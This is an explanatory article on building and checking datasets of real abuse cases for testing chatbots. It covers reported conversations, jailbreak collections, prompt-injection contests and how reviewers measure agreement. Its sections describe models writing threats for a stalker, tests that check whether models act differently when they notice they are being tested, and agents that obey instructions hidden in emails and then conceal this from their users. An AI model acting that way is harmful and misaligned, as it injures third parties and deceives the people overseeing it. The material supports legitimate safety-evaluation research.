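# Testing deployed language models on abuse cases reported by users and checked by people

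## What is a user-reported, human-verified abuse dataset?

A user-reported, human-verified abuse dataset is a collection of real conversations, reported by users and then checked by other people, in which a chatbot did harm, helped someone do harm, or was the target of harm. The chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. Developers test each new model before release, often with questions that staff or other models wrote for the purpose. Reported cases add failures that have already affected someone. Few known datasets are both reported by users and checked by people, though many more have one of the two properties. The word "abuse" also has at least three meanings in this field.

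### One invented case

Suppose a man whose partner has left him asks a chatbot to help him write to her. His early requests are harmless, but over several turns he asks for something harsher, and by the fourth reply the model is writing threats, which he sends. His conversation is a tiny part of the model's production traffic (the conversations real users have with a released model), and the developer's staff don't know about it until somebody complains.

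The former partner complains through a form on the developer's website. Her complaint is a user report, which is a notice that a model's output or use was harmful or wrong. Such reports can come through a button, a form, a bounty (a reward for finding faults) or a public post. The person reporting isn't always a user of the model. The man who typed the requests got what he wanted, so he has no reason to report anything. The woman who complained may never have used the chatbot, and she can attach only the messages that reached her.

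A reviewer at the company then checks that the exchange in her report is authentic, breaks a stated rule and is correctly labelled. This check is called human verification. The reviewer looks up the conversation in the company's records, matches it to the messages, compares the replies with the rule on threats, and notes which reply broke it. If the man had been drafting dialogue for a crime novel and the reviewer missed this, the dataset would gain a label error, a test case whose recorded verdict is wrong. Before the case goes in, someone also de-identifies it by removing names and other details that could identify the people involved.

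Months later, the developer has a new model to test, and engineers replay the case. They keep the earlier part of the conversation fixed and have the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, applies this procedure to conversations with OpenAI's earlier models. The man's conversation already contains several replies from the old model, which the new model processes as if it had written them. This kind of replay is called prefilling. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to steering a ship that is already moving, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written. An autograder, a model that scores another model's replies against a written policy, then marks the new reply as acceptable or not.

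A pass on this case proves little, because a model that refused every request mentioning a former partner would also pass. That model would refuse to help a woman who wants a firm letter telling a former partner to leave her alone. Refusing an acceptable request is called over-refusal, and testers need harmless requests to detect it. A fail doesn't measure prevalence, which is the share of all replies in ordinary use that show a given failure.

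Tests can also become too easy, which testers call saturation. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on an older test set, so it no longer registered small changes in safety. Another concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues work from real conversations partly because models can generally recognise the usual tests as tests.

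A lawsuit from April 2026 resembles the invented case, though it contains only one side's allegations. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is a complaint on behalf of a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly had ChatGPT write clinical-looking psychological reports about her. He sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The firm says that an automated system at OpenAI flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut it down, and that an employee reviewed the account, called the shutdown a mistake and restored access within two days. In November the woman sent OpenAI a Notice of Abuse, which the company called "extremely serious and troubling." The firm alleges that OpenAI did nothing more.

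She did not have the chat logs. Edelson PC worked from the documents the man had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, his emails with OpenAI, and changes in his behaviour. The employee could see the account, which the firm says held conversations naming people the man was stalking. On these allegations, the weapons label may have been wrong and the account still dangerous. A reviewer who checks only whether the machine's label is correct can miss the danger.

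### Three meanings of "abuse"

An abuse dataset, in the broad sense, is a collection of real exchanges in which someone misused a model, someone insulted or harassed it, or the model harmed its user. Most datasets focus on one of these.

In the invented case, abuse means misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm somebody else. Collections of jailbreaks usually cover this kind of abuse. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Testers assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. The man in the invented case kept asking and did not need a jailbreak.

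An older line of research studies abuse that people direct at the machine. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected conversations with three systems: a social chatbot, an assistant that sold carbon offsets, and a version of ELIZA, the rule-based imitation of a psychotherapist. The system itself was the target of 92% of the abuse. Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40%, while racism was rare and mostly aimed at third parties. A classifier trained on such data might be good at spotting insults to a chatbot, but there is no reason to expect it to notice a polite request for help with stalking.

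The remaining meaning of "abuse" is harm that the model does to its own user. Anthropic prefills its models with real conversations in which users wrote about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, and checks whether the newer model changes course. The failure is in how the model answers a person in trouble, even if nobody in the conversation is attacking anyone.

The categories overlap. The *Doe* complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed the man's delusions, which is harm to the user, and helped him harass his former girlfriend, which is misuse. Some collections cut across all three meanings because they select cases by a different criterion. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes failures that could hurt the company that runs the chatbot, through its reputation, legal liability or finances. One of its ten categories covers bad guidance to vulnerable people, but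 a user's injury is included because it also endangers the company. *RealHarm* attributes only 15% of the incidents reviewed to intentional abuse and 76% to flaws in the model.

### Four kinds of test material

Reported cases are one source of test prompts among several. The table sets them beside the main alternatives.

| Material | Who wrote the prompt | Why testers chose it | Who labelled it |
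|---|---|---|---|
| Reported and verified cases | A real user | Somebody complained about the exchange | A human reviewer |
| Representative samples | A real user | By chance: a random draw from production traffic, whatever the content | Often an autograder |
| Red-team attacks | Hired people, volunteers or models trying to make a system fail | To expose a weakness | Human annotators or an autograder |
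| Synthetic tests | Staff or a model, working from a list of risks | To cover an item on the list | The writer sets the category; raters or classifiers judge the replies |

When a case is replayed on a new model, the reviewer's verdict applies only to the original reply. The new reply needs its own verdict, which usually comes from an autograder. Human verification of the case therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person has checked the new model's score.

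*RealHarm* is a public example of reported and checked material. Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, and from other sources including social media and news sites. They kept only 68 conversations, partly because they required the exact conversation, or significant portions of it, to be public.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that used a representative sample instead. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company drew uniformly from text conversations with the previous model, using only those of ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve models. Sol rewrote the last reply in each conversation, and an automatic system labelled the results. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns in ordinary use would break its harassment policy. User complaints could not support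 such an estimate because they are not a random sample. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one such reply. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

Red-teaming means deliberate attempts by hired people, volunteers or models to make a system fail. Researchers once paid crowd workers to do much of this work by provoking chatbots into offensive replies. Models now do a good deal of it. Attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data. OpenAI did this to test whether Astra could also resist attacks unlike those it had trained on.

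A synthetic test starts from a list of risks and need not target a particular model. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, recommends writing a few dozen example queries by hand for each category in the product's safety policies, then using software to expand this "seed" set. This method covers the policies evenly. Le Jeune and colleagues describe AIR-Bench, a test set of about 6,000 synthetic prompts in 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. They object that such work can focus on risks that worry regulators and miss the ones that occur in use.

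Some material falls between these kinds. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data". These are challenging prompts, meaning production prompts that testers chose because earlier models handled them badly. The difficult cases came from real use, but OpenAI does not describe the conversations as user reports, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

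### Reported, real and verified

Being reported, being real and being checked are separate properties of an abuse case. Someone can report a case that isn't real, and a real case may never have been checked.

*ConvAbuse* contains real conversations labelled by people, but users did not report them. The researchers searched conversation records for lists of offensive terms, added conversations without any of those terms, and gave the results to eight gender studies students. At least three students rated each example. Cercas Curry and colleagues kept every rating because the students often disagreed for good reasons, especially about whether abuse was explicit or implied. The random sample behind the GPT-5.6 estimate is also real data, but users did not report the cases and people did not label each reply.

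Unverified reports are easy to find. OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) is an entry on the *Doe* lawsuit in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its summary, tagged "AI generated", begins with what the woman alleges but then presents OpenAI's failure to restrict the man's access as fact. Such entries are records of accusations and should not be counted as confirmed cases. For *RealHarm*, by contrast, Le Jeune and colleagues asked for credible evidence, such as screenshots consistent with the system in question, or for confirmation by reliable news organisations, the developer or specialist publications. This is a real check, though weaker than one a developer can make with its own records.

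A human-checked dataset can also include conversations that never took place. Half of *RealHarm* consists of corrected versions of its 68 bad conversations, in which a model drafted better replies and the researchers edited them. The corrected versions are useful for testing whether a safety filter raises false alarms.

Even "real" means different things to different authors. In *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, a survey of safety testing, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) count crowd workers' attacks and red-teaming as "real adversarial data", along with text from the internet. They use the term to distinguish this data from templates and model-written prompts. A crowd worker's attack is real in that a person wrote it, but that person wasn't trying to hurt anyone.

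### Early history: Tay and the voice assistants

People were collecting such failures before today's chatbots existed. Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. By 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft took Tay offline. Because the posts were public, outsiders could record them without access to Microsoft's systems, and one exchange, in which Tay called the Holocaust "made up", became an entry in *RealHarm* nine years later.

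Research on harassment of voice assistants began with prompts that testers wrote themselves. For Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017), a journalist made harassing remarks to four commercial assistants, which mostly evaded them and rarely objected. In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser instead based their prompts on real customer remarks. They had 360,000 conversations from a university chatbot competition, and a keyword search suggested that about 4% contained sexually explicit remarks. They distilled a random sample of these remarks into 35 prompts, which they tested on Alexa, Siri and a range of other systems. They were concerned that habits formed on a machine might carry over to people, not that the machines suffered.

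The 689 replies were mostly poor. Commercial assistants tended to evade the abuse, although Siri often told the user off for sexual insults. Systems that learned from conversation data sometimes gave replies that could pass for flirting. So did a system that the researchers trained on text without profanity, which led them to doubt that dirty training data was the cause. Two people of similar background labelled the replies, and the researchers wanted a wider group of judges.

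*A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) started from 600,000 conversations, about 5% of which contained abuse, and wrote 109 prompts. These drew 2,441 replies, which 472 crowd workers rated for appropriateness. Polite refusal scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, both at about 0.34. Alexa politely refused only 2% of the time, and Microsoft's Cortana 17%. These figures describe assistants from 2018 and don't apply to current models.

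To protect customers, Cercas Curry and Rieser could not quote real abusive remarks in either study, so they wrote "prototypical" versions to use as prompts. In 2019 legal restrictions kept them from releasing even these prompts as a set. Other researchers got the replies and the type of each prompt, but saw only the few prompts that were printed as examples.

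## Where do the reports and conversations come from?

Cercas Curry and Rieser based their test prompts on a chatbot competition's logs, not on user reports. Test sets still use logs, but they also draw on feedback buttons, free chat services, forum posts, incident databases and contests with prize money. The source affects which failures a dataset contains, since the dataset leaves out any conversation that nobody submits and no program selects. It also affects how much of each conversation is included.

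### Feedback buttons

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, but few people press them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of records from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to low motivation, because rating a reply interrupts work. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a slightly higher rate for an AI tool that comments on research papers. Over thirteen weeks, its users voted up 1.5% of its comments and voted down 1.0%. Neither tool is a consumer chatbot, and people who discuss personal matters with a chatbot may use the buttons more or less often than these users did.

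People complain far more often inside the conversation. When Nam and colleagues had a model rate the tone of developers' messages, it found some sentiment in about 8% of turns, most of it negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 public conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. Little of this feedback concerns harm. For example, a request to label the axis of a graph counts because it implies that the first graph fell short. A complaint typed to the model also goes unnoticed unless somebody searches the logs for it. Positive feedback is even rarer, since people often just end the conversation once they have what they wanted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts it at 1.25% of user messages.

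When a user presses the feedback button, the developer gets the transcript but little explanation. A rating of Claude applies to the whole conversation, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), so it doesn't show which reply the user disliked. The developer also doesn't learn what the user did next. Anthropic's prefilled tests on suicide and self-harm start from conversations that users shared anonymously through the feedback button. To see the model's underlying tendencies, Anthropic runs these tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation on Claude.ai begins. The tests therefore leave out instructions that may have shaped the original replies.

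Written comments could fill some of these gaps, but users rarely give detailed ones. Participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described corrections that didn't get the chatbot back on track. When users were under deadline pressure or little was at stake, they passed its output on to others with minimal checking, which left them poorly placed to report false answers.

### Who has a reason to report?

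A person who gets harmful help has little reason to report it, and if the man in the invented case gave any feedback, it would be a thumbs-up.

There is some evidence that this happens. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led users to praise the reply were slightly more toxic than messages drawn at random. When they read the praised exchanges, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In one of their two datasets, many of the praised prompts were jailbreak attempts, and users gave the praise to encourage the model to continue. Users typed all of this praise into the chat, so the findings may not apply to feedback buttons. Still, a developer who looks for abuse only in thumbs-down conversations is probably searching the wrong set.

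Whether users complain about a chatbot that misleads them seems to depend on whether they notice. Sharma and colleagues ran a classifier over more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, to find those in which the model might distort the user's beliefs, pass moral judgement on the user's behalf or take over a personal decision. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average where the user had visibly come to believe something false. It was well below average where users had acted on the model's words, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. These conversations often contained signs of regret, and some users wrote "It wasn't me" about the messages they had sent. People who rate conversations are self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply.

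User reports therefore tend to be about outputs that upset people or misled them in a way they later discovered. Deliberate misuse is mostly discovered through classifiers, bounties and contests. Victims outside the conversation, like the woman in the *Doe* lawsuit, have a strong motive to report but often lack the transcript.

### Production logs flagged by classifiers

A classifier here is a program that scans conversations and labels those of a given kind, even if nobody has complained. Anthropic runs a small model over active chats on Claude.ai to detect talk of suicide and self-harm, including fictional scenarios, and shows the user a banner with helplines when it finds any. Other classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and Anthropic disables an account once it has confirmed that the owner is a minor.

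This route can preserve more information than any other, because a developer's own records may include the earlier turns, the model version and the system prompt. However, the developer may not keep those records for long. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to follow a trend over a year, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period.

One snapshot of ordinary use contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. At those rates, reviewers reading at random would need a long time to collect many cases, which is the main reason to have a classifier search first.

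The drawback is that a classifier finds only what it was designed to detect, and it flags some conversations by mistake. One classifier in the study, meant to find users who treated Claude as their master, also flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues validated their classifiers but still warn that the results are not precise estimates. They worked largely from machine-written summaries of groups of conversations, and nobody viewed a user's data without permission. The conversations are real, but no person has confirmed the labels on most of them. The method also treats each conversation separately, so a user who returns every night with the same delusion looks like many unconnected cases.

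### Free chat services and public logs

Researchers outside the large companies seldom get access to production traffic. Some have put a chatbot online themselves and published what people typed.

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two free chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to agree to the collection and sharing of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 this produced 1,039,785 public conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The project suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money. The server received each turn separately, so Zhao and colleagues joined the turns into conversations by matching their text, internet addresses and browser details. The public release keeps the time, the model version, the user's country and state, and a scrambled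 form of the internet address. Software removed names, phone numbers and similar details.

WildChat's users wanted free access to a good model and weren't reporting anything. Zhao and colleagues searched the conversations for abuse afterwards, using two automatic toxicity classifiers. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers examined examples that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. An abuse dataset drawn from WildChat with a single classifier would therefore miss many toxic turns, and its contents would depend on the choice of classifier. It would also be mostly sexual, since sexual content made up 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged as toxic.

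Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating on social media. Of the seven common ones that Zhao and colleagues counted, the most frequent appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, so a few people can fill a large part of such a collection. Success rates for the seven ranged from about 16% to 71%. An attempt counted as successful if at least one classifier flagged the chatbot's reply, and no person confirmed that the reply was harmful.

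The other large public log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models. They come from a demonstration site for the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and say which answer is better. Each record gives the model's name, the language, the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier for every message, and whether personal information was removed. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to put hostile and explicit prompts near the start. A transcript may not show whether someone insulted a chatbot to see what it would do or because they had lost their temper.

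Zhao and colleagues found more toxicity in WildChat, whose users came to get something done, than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came to test models. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's free, anonymous access to a strong model may have attracted misuse.

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds human labels to a narrower part of the Vicuna traffic, a random sample of users' opening messages from two weeks in spring 2023. Four of the researchers labelled 720 messages as a trial and found only 7.22% of them toxic, so most of the work of labelling everything by hand would have gone into harmless messages. Instead, they ran the first batch of 7,599 messages through Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, and accepted the 4,668 lowest-scoring ones as non-toxic without labelling them. On the trial data, this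 filter would have missed one toxic message in 48.

The researchers labelled the remaining 2,931 messages and later another 2,756. Two people reviewed each message and discussed any disagreement, and the researchers then used GPT-4 to look for mistakes among the non-toxic ones. The finished set has 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. Close to half of the messages have no human label. The labels also cover only the first message of each conversation, so they would miss abuse that builds up over several turns, as in the invented case.

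### Screenshots and incident databases

People also publish conversations themselves, to warn others, embarrass a company or get a laugh. *RealHarm* draws on such posts, news stories and an incident database, so it reflects what people find worth publishing. Damage to the company's reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of the incidents reviewed. Le Jeune and colleagues think this is partly because they relied on public reports. Bad advice to a lonely person may never become public, because it makes less of a story than a chatbot swearing at a delivery firm's customer.

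Public posts also leave out a lot of context. A *RealHarm* record has a link to the source, the conversation, and one line about the system, such as "A helpful assistant called ChatGPT". That line takes the place of the system prompt, which outsiders usually can't see, and the record has no separate entry for the model version. A screenshot may also start after the user told the chatbot what to say.

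The RICoTA dataset consists entirely of screenshots of conversations with Luda, a Korean social chatbot with the character of a female college student. Luda became popular across the country in early 2021. Some users tried to "tame" it by shaping its answers to their own taste, often in sexual ways. Its replies caused a controversy, and the service closed for a long overhaul.

Fans had been posting their chats on a forum similar to Reddit. In 2022 four researchers published a collection of these posts, covering the service from its opening to its closure. They discarded images that were too noisy or showed no dialogue, which left 639 screenshots. Three native Korean speakers labelled each one by type of conversation and by what the user seemed to be testing. For *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers then removed 30 screenshots on which the annotators had failed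 to agree, leaving 609. They extracted the text with image-reading software, and a paid worker corrected typos, deleted stray text and restored the emojis that the software had dropped. They kept each post's title with the conversation because it often showed what the user was trying to do.

Choi and colleagues call RICoTA a red-teaming dataset, but 300 of its 609 conversations are labeled "no test", meaning casual talk with no specific purpose. Another 109 are technical tests, and 70 raise social issues to see how Luda reacts. Attempts at taming account for 59, hate speech or harassment for 51, and attempts to extract private information for 20. The human check was also limited. Annotators classified the conversations, but Choi and colleagues did not use the original collection's label for authenticity. RICoTA's records also don't include which version of Luda was used.

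People generally don't report their own misuse, but the forum is an exception. Users who had manipulated Luda posted the results there because other fans wanted to see them. Something similar may happen on Reddit, where people share their conversations with companion chatbots. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used an automatic score and found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of the shared dialogues. In most of these, the user had introduced it. People choose what to share, so this percentage can't be applied to all companion chats.

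### Contests and bug bounties

Contests and bounties offer people money, rank or both for submitting successful attacks, and they attract people who enjoy breaking things.

Lakera, an AI security company, built its b3 benchmark from Gandalf Agent Breaker, a game in which players attack ten simulated AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as talk. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, recruited 947 players and randomly assigned each to one of seven underlying models. An automatic scorer rated each attack from 0 to 100 by how closely the result matched the attacker's goal, and a score above 75 opened the next level. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75.

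An attack may succeed once by luck, because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. Bazinska and colleagues therefore ran every successful attack again on all seven models and averaged the scores. They kept the seven best attacks for each combination of agent and defence level, 210 in total, or about 0.1% of those they had collected. The selected attacks averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those in the public release, from which the researchers had removed the strongest, averaged 0.18. Re-running the attacks confirms that they work, but it doesn't involve a person judging whether the result is harmful.

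Another security company, Gray Swan, runs a public contest on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 464 participants, 41 scenarios, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, so comparisons between contests depend on which rate each one reports.

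In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program verified that the agent had carried out the specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. A judge model then scored the agent's final message to the user from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether it hid the attack, and every score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the judge model, and none required a human reviewer to confirm a success.

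Contest data is missing very little context, because the organisers wrote it, but it has no real victims or realistic attackers. The participants could read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not a measure of how often they happen. A few skilled people also accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, much as a few users accounted for many of the copied jailbreaks in WildChat.

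Gray Swan had repeated the contest several times by August 2026. The company also runs a bug bounty that comes closer to ordinary use, because it targets "production agent harnesses", the software through which released models use tools. The bounty lasts three weeks and offers large prizes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the developer that published the report, is one of the bounty's sponsors.

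### Trolls and honest mistakes

Some people who send feedback want to do damage. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the public and hoped to improve it with what users said. Crowd workers rated 31% of users' messages in a sample as poor, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the sample. The sample contained no verdicts from the users themselves, so these figures don't measure how often users make false reports.

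Ju and colleagues simulated false verdicts. They took messages that crowd workers had already labelled safe or unsafe and assigned them to imaginary users, half of them honest and half trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on this mixture was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 4% when all the users were honest. The best remedy discarded everything from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, then discarded suspicious labels from everyone else. This reduced the error to 12%. Against trolls who called everything unsafe, the case closest to a campaign of false reports, it reduced the error from 22% to 10%. But against trolls who submitted only disguised unsafe messages and marked them safe, it raised the error from 21% to 28%.

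The remedy depends on knowing which reports came from the same person. Anonymity makes people more willing to share conversations on forums, but it also hides a poster's earlier reports, so reviewers have a harder time deciding whether to trust the poster.

Honest users can be wrong too, but there is little evidence on how often reports of harm are correct. The closest recent figures are for ordinary complaints. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' complaints from public conversations and noticed that many were matters of taste. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, which was not the chatbot's mistake. A model judged 47.9% of the complaints to be relevant to anyone asking the same question, and a person who checked 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86.1% of them. A relevant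 complaint can still be false, so the 47.9% isn't an accuracy rate.

The makers of the paper-commenting tool examined the comments that users had voted down. They found that 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands for detail, and another 6% came from errors in reading the file, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. So roughly three in four down-votes were for an identifiable fault. The voters were probably researchers judging comments on academic papers, and people reporting threats or bad medical advice may judge better or worse.

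Some evidence suggests that a model used to screen complaints may overlook the faults that took a user to notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise replies with and without the user's complaint, then selected the real conversations in which only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem. A judge model preferred the fixed reply in only 34% to 54% of these cases. This evidence is shaky because another automatic judge decided what counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators.

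### The main collections compared

| Collection | Size | Real users? | User-reported? | Human-verified? | Date of material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Zhao and colleagues | 1,039,785 conversations | Yes | No | No; classifiers, with some manual checks | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | 1,000,000 conversations | Yes, many of them testing models | No | No; one classifier | April to August 2023 |
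| ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues | 10,166 opening messages | Yes | No | Somewhat over half | March to April 2023 |
| RICoTA, Choi and colleagues | 609 conversations | Yes | Posted by users, not necessarily as complaints | Type and purpose only | Published 2025; screenshots collected by 2022 |
| *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues | 68 real conversations and 68 corrected versions | Yes, in the original 68 | Partly; also news stories and incident reports | Yes, from public evidence | Published 2025; incidents from 2016 onwards |
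| Rated Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues | Over 500,000 sampled | Yes | Rated up or down | No; classifiers | Late 2024 to late 2025 |
| b3, Bazinska and colleagues | 194,331 attacks, 210 selected | Players attacking simulated agents | Contest entries | No; automatic scoring and re-runs | Published 2025 |
| Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 attempts, 8,648 successes | Contestants attacking simulated agents | Contest entries | No; program checks and a judge model | Published 2026 |

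*RealHarm* comes closest to being both user-reported and human-verified, and is the smallest collection in the table. The two collections of a million conversations each are neither user-reported nor human-verified.

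## What does human review add, and where does it go wrong?

People use "verified" for several different checks, and a case can pass one and fail the others. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune and colleagues checked that each conversation had taken place. Annotators sorted the RICoTA screenshots by type of conversation, and programs confirmed that attacks in Gray Swan's contest had worked.

### What a reviewer decides

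The complaint in the invented case raises at least five questions: whether the exchange is authentic, whether anyone can reproduce it, whether it breaks the written policy, how severe the harm is, and what the model should have replied.

A developer can use its own records to determine whether a reported reply is authentic, but reproducing the reply is harder. If a model gives a harmful reply in 5% of attempts, a reviewer who tries the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce the reply is therefore weak evidence against the report.

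*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates the policy question into whether somebody tried to cause or obtain harm (intent) and whether harmful material appears in the conversation (content). A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. Asking for a summary of a public forum thread shows no harmful intent, but the summary may repeat harassment from the thread.

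Many datasets have only one label for the whole exchange. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters may judge the request along with the model's reply, even when the instructions ask them to judge the reply alone. A reviewer who does this could record a good refusal as a failure.

Two replies can break the same rule but differ greatly in danger. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) grades unsafe replies on four levels, from negligible to high, which combine how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), also from OpenAI, uses a scale from 0 to 7.

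Reviewers also need to say what a good reply would have been, because "should have refused" is often too crude. Yuan and colleagues train models to choose among a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the invented case, a good version of the model's fourth reply might decline to write the threat and suggest that the man stop contacting her.

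### How a review process works

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site chooses cases for experts to review. The site reviews posts, not chatbot conversations, but much of the process would carry over. Candidates come from user reports and from samples of what users see. A program selects the candidates least like the cases already collected, so that experts don't spend time on familiar examples.

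Experts then label the selected posts under a specific version of the policy, and the company saves the labeled posts as a fixed version of the dataset. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the whole set. Comparing the old and new labels shows which cases the change affected.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, applied a similar process to chatbot replies. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 replies as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, using guidelines with definitions and examples. Some replies went to more than one annotator, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels, a step known as adjudication. Annotators should work separately, since a second reviewer who can see the first verdict may just accept it.

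The usual measure of how well two raters agree is Cohen's kappa, written κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "violation". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Chance agreement can be very high when violations are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares human verdicts with those of a committee of three language models on 30 recorded runs of AI agents. The people found five violations. The committee found only one of these, but its verdict matched the human one on 24 of the 30 runs, or 80%. It must therefore have missed four violations and raised two false alarms, which means that it flagged three runs in all. Raters who flag five and three runs out of 30 would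 agree on about 77% by chance:

p_e = (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30) ≈ 0.77

Kappa is then only 0.14. A committee that never flagged anything would have agreed with the people on 25 runs, one more than the real committee, but its kappa would be 0.

A high kappa shows that reviewers agree with one another, but they may agree on the wrong label. Tian and colleagues therefore also compare reviewers' labels with the experts' labels. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the experts, they have probably all misunderstood a rule in the same way and need retraining. Disagreement among reviewers may mean that the policy is unclear or that the training failed.

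### Two reviews of 10,000 reports

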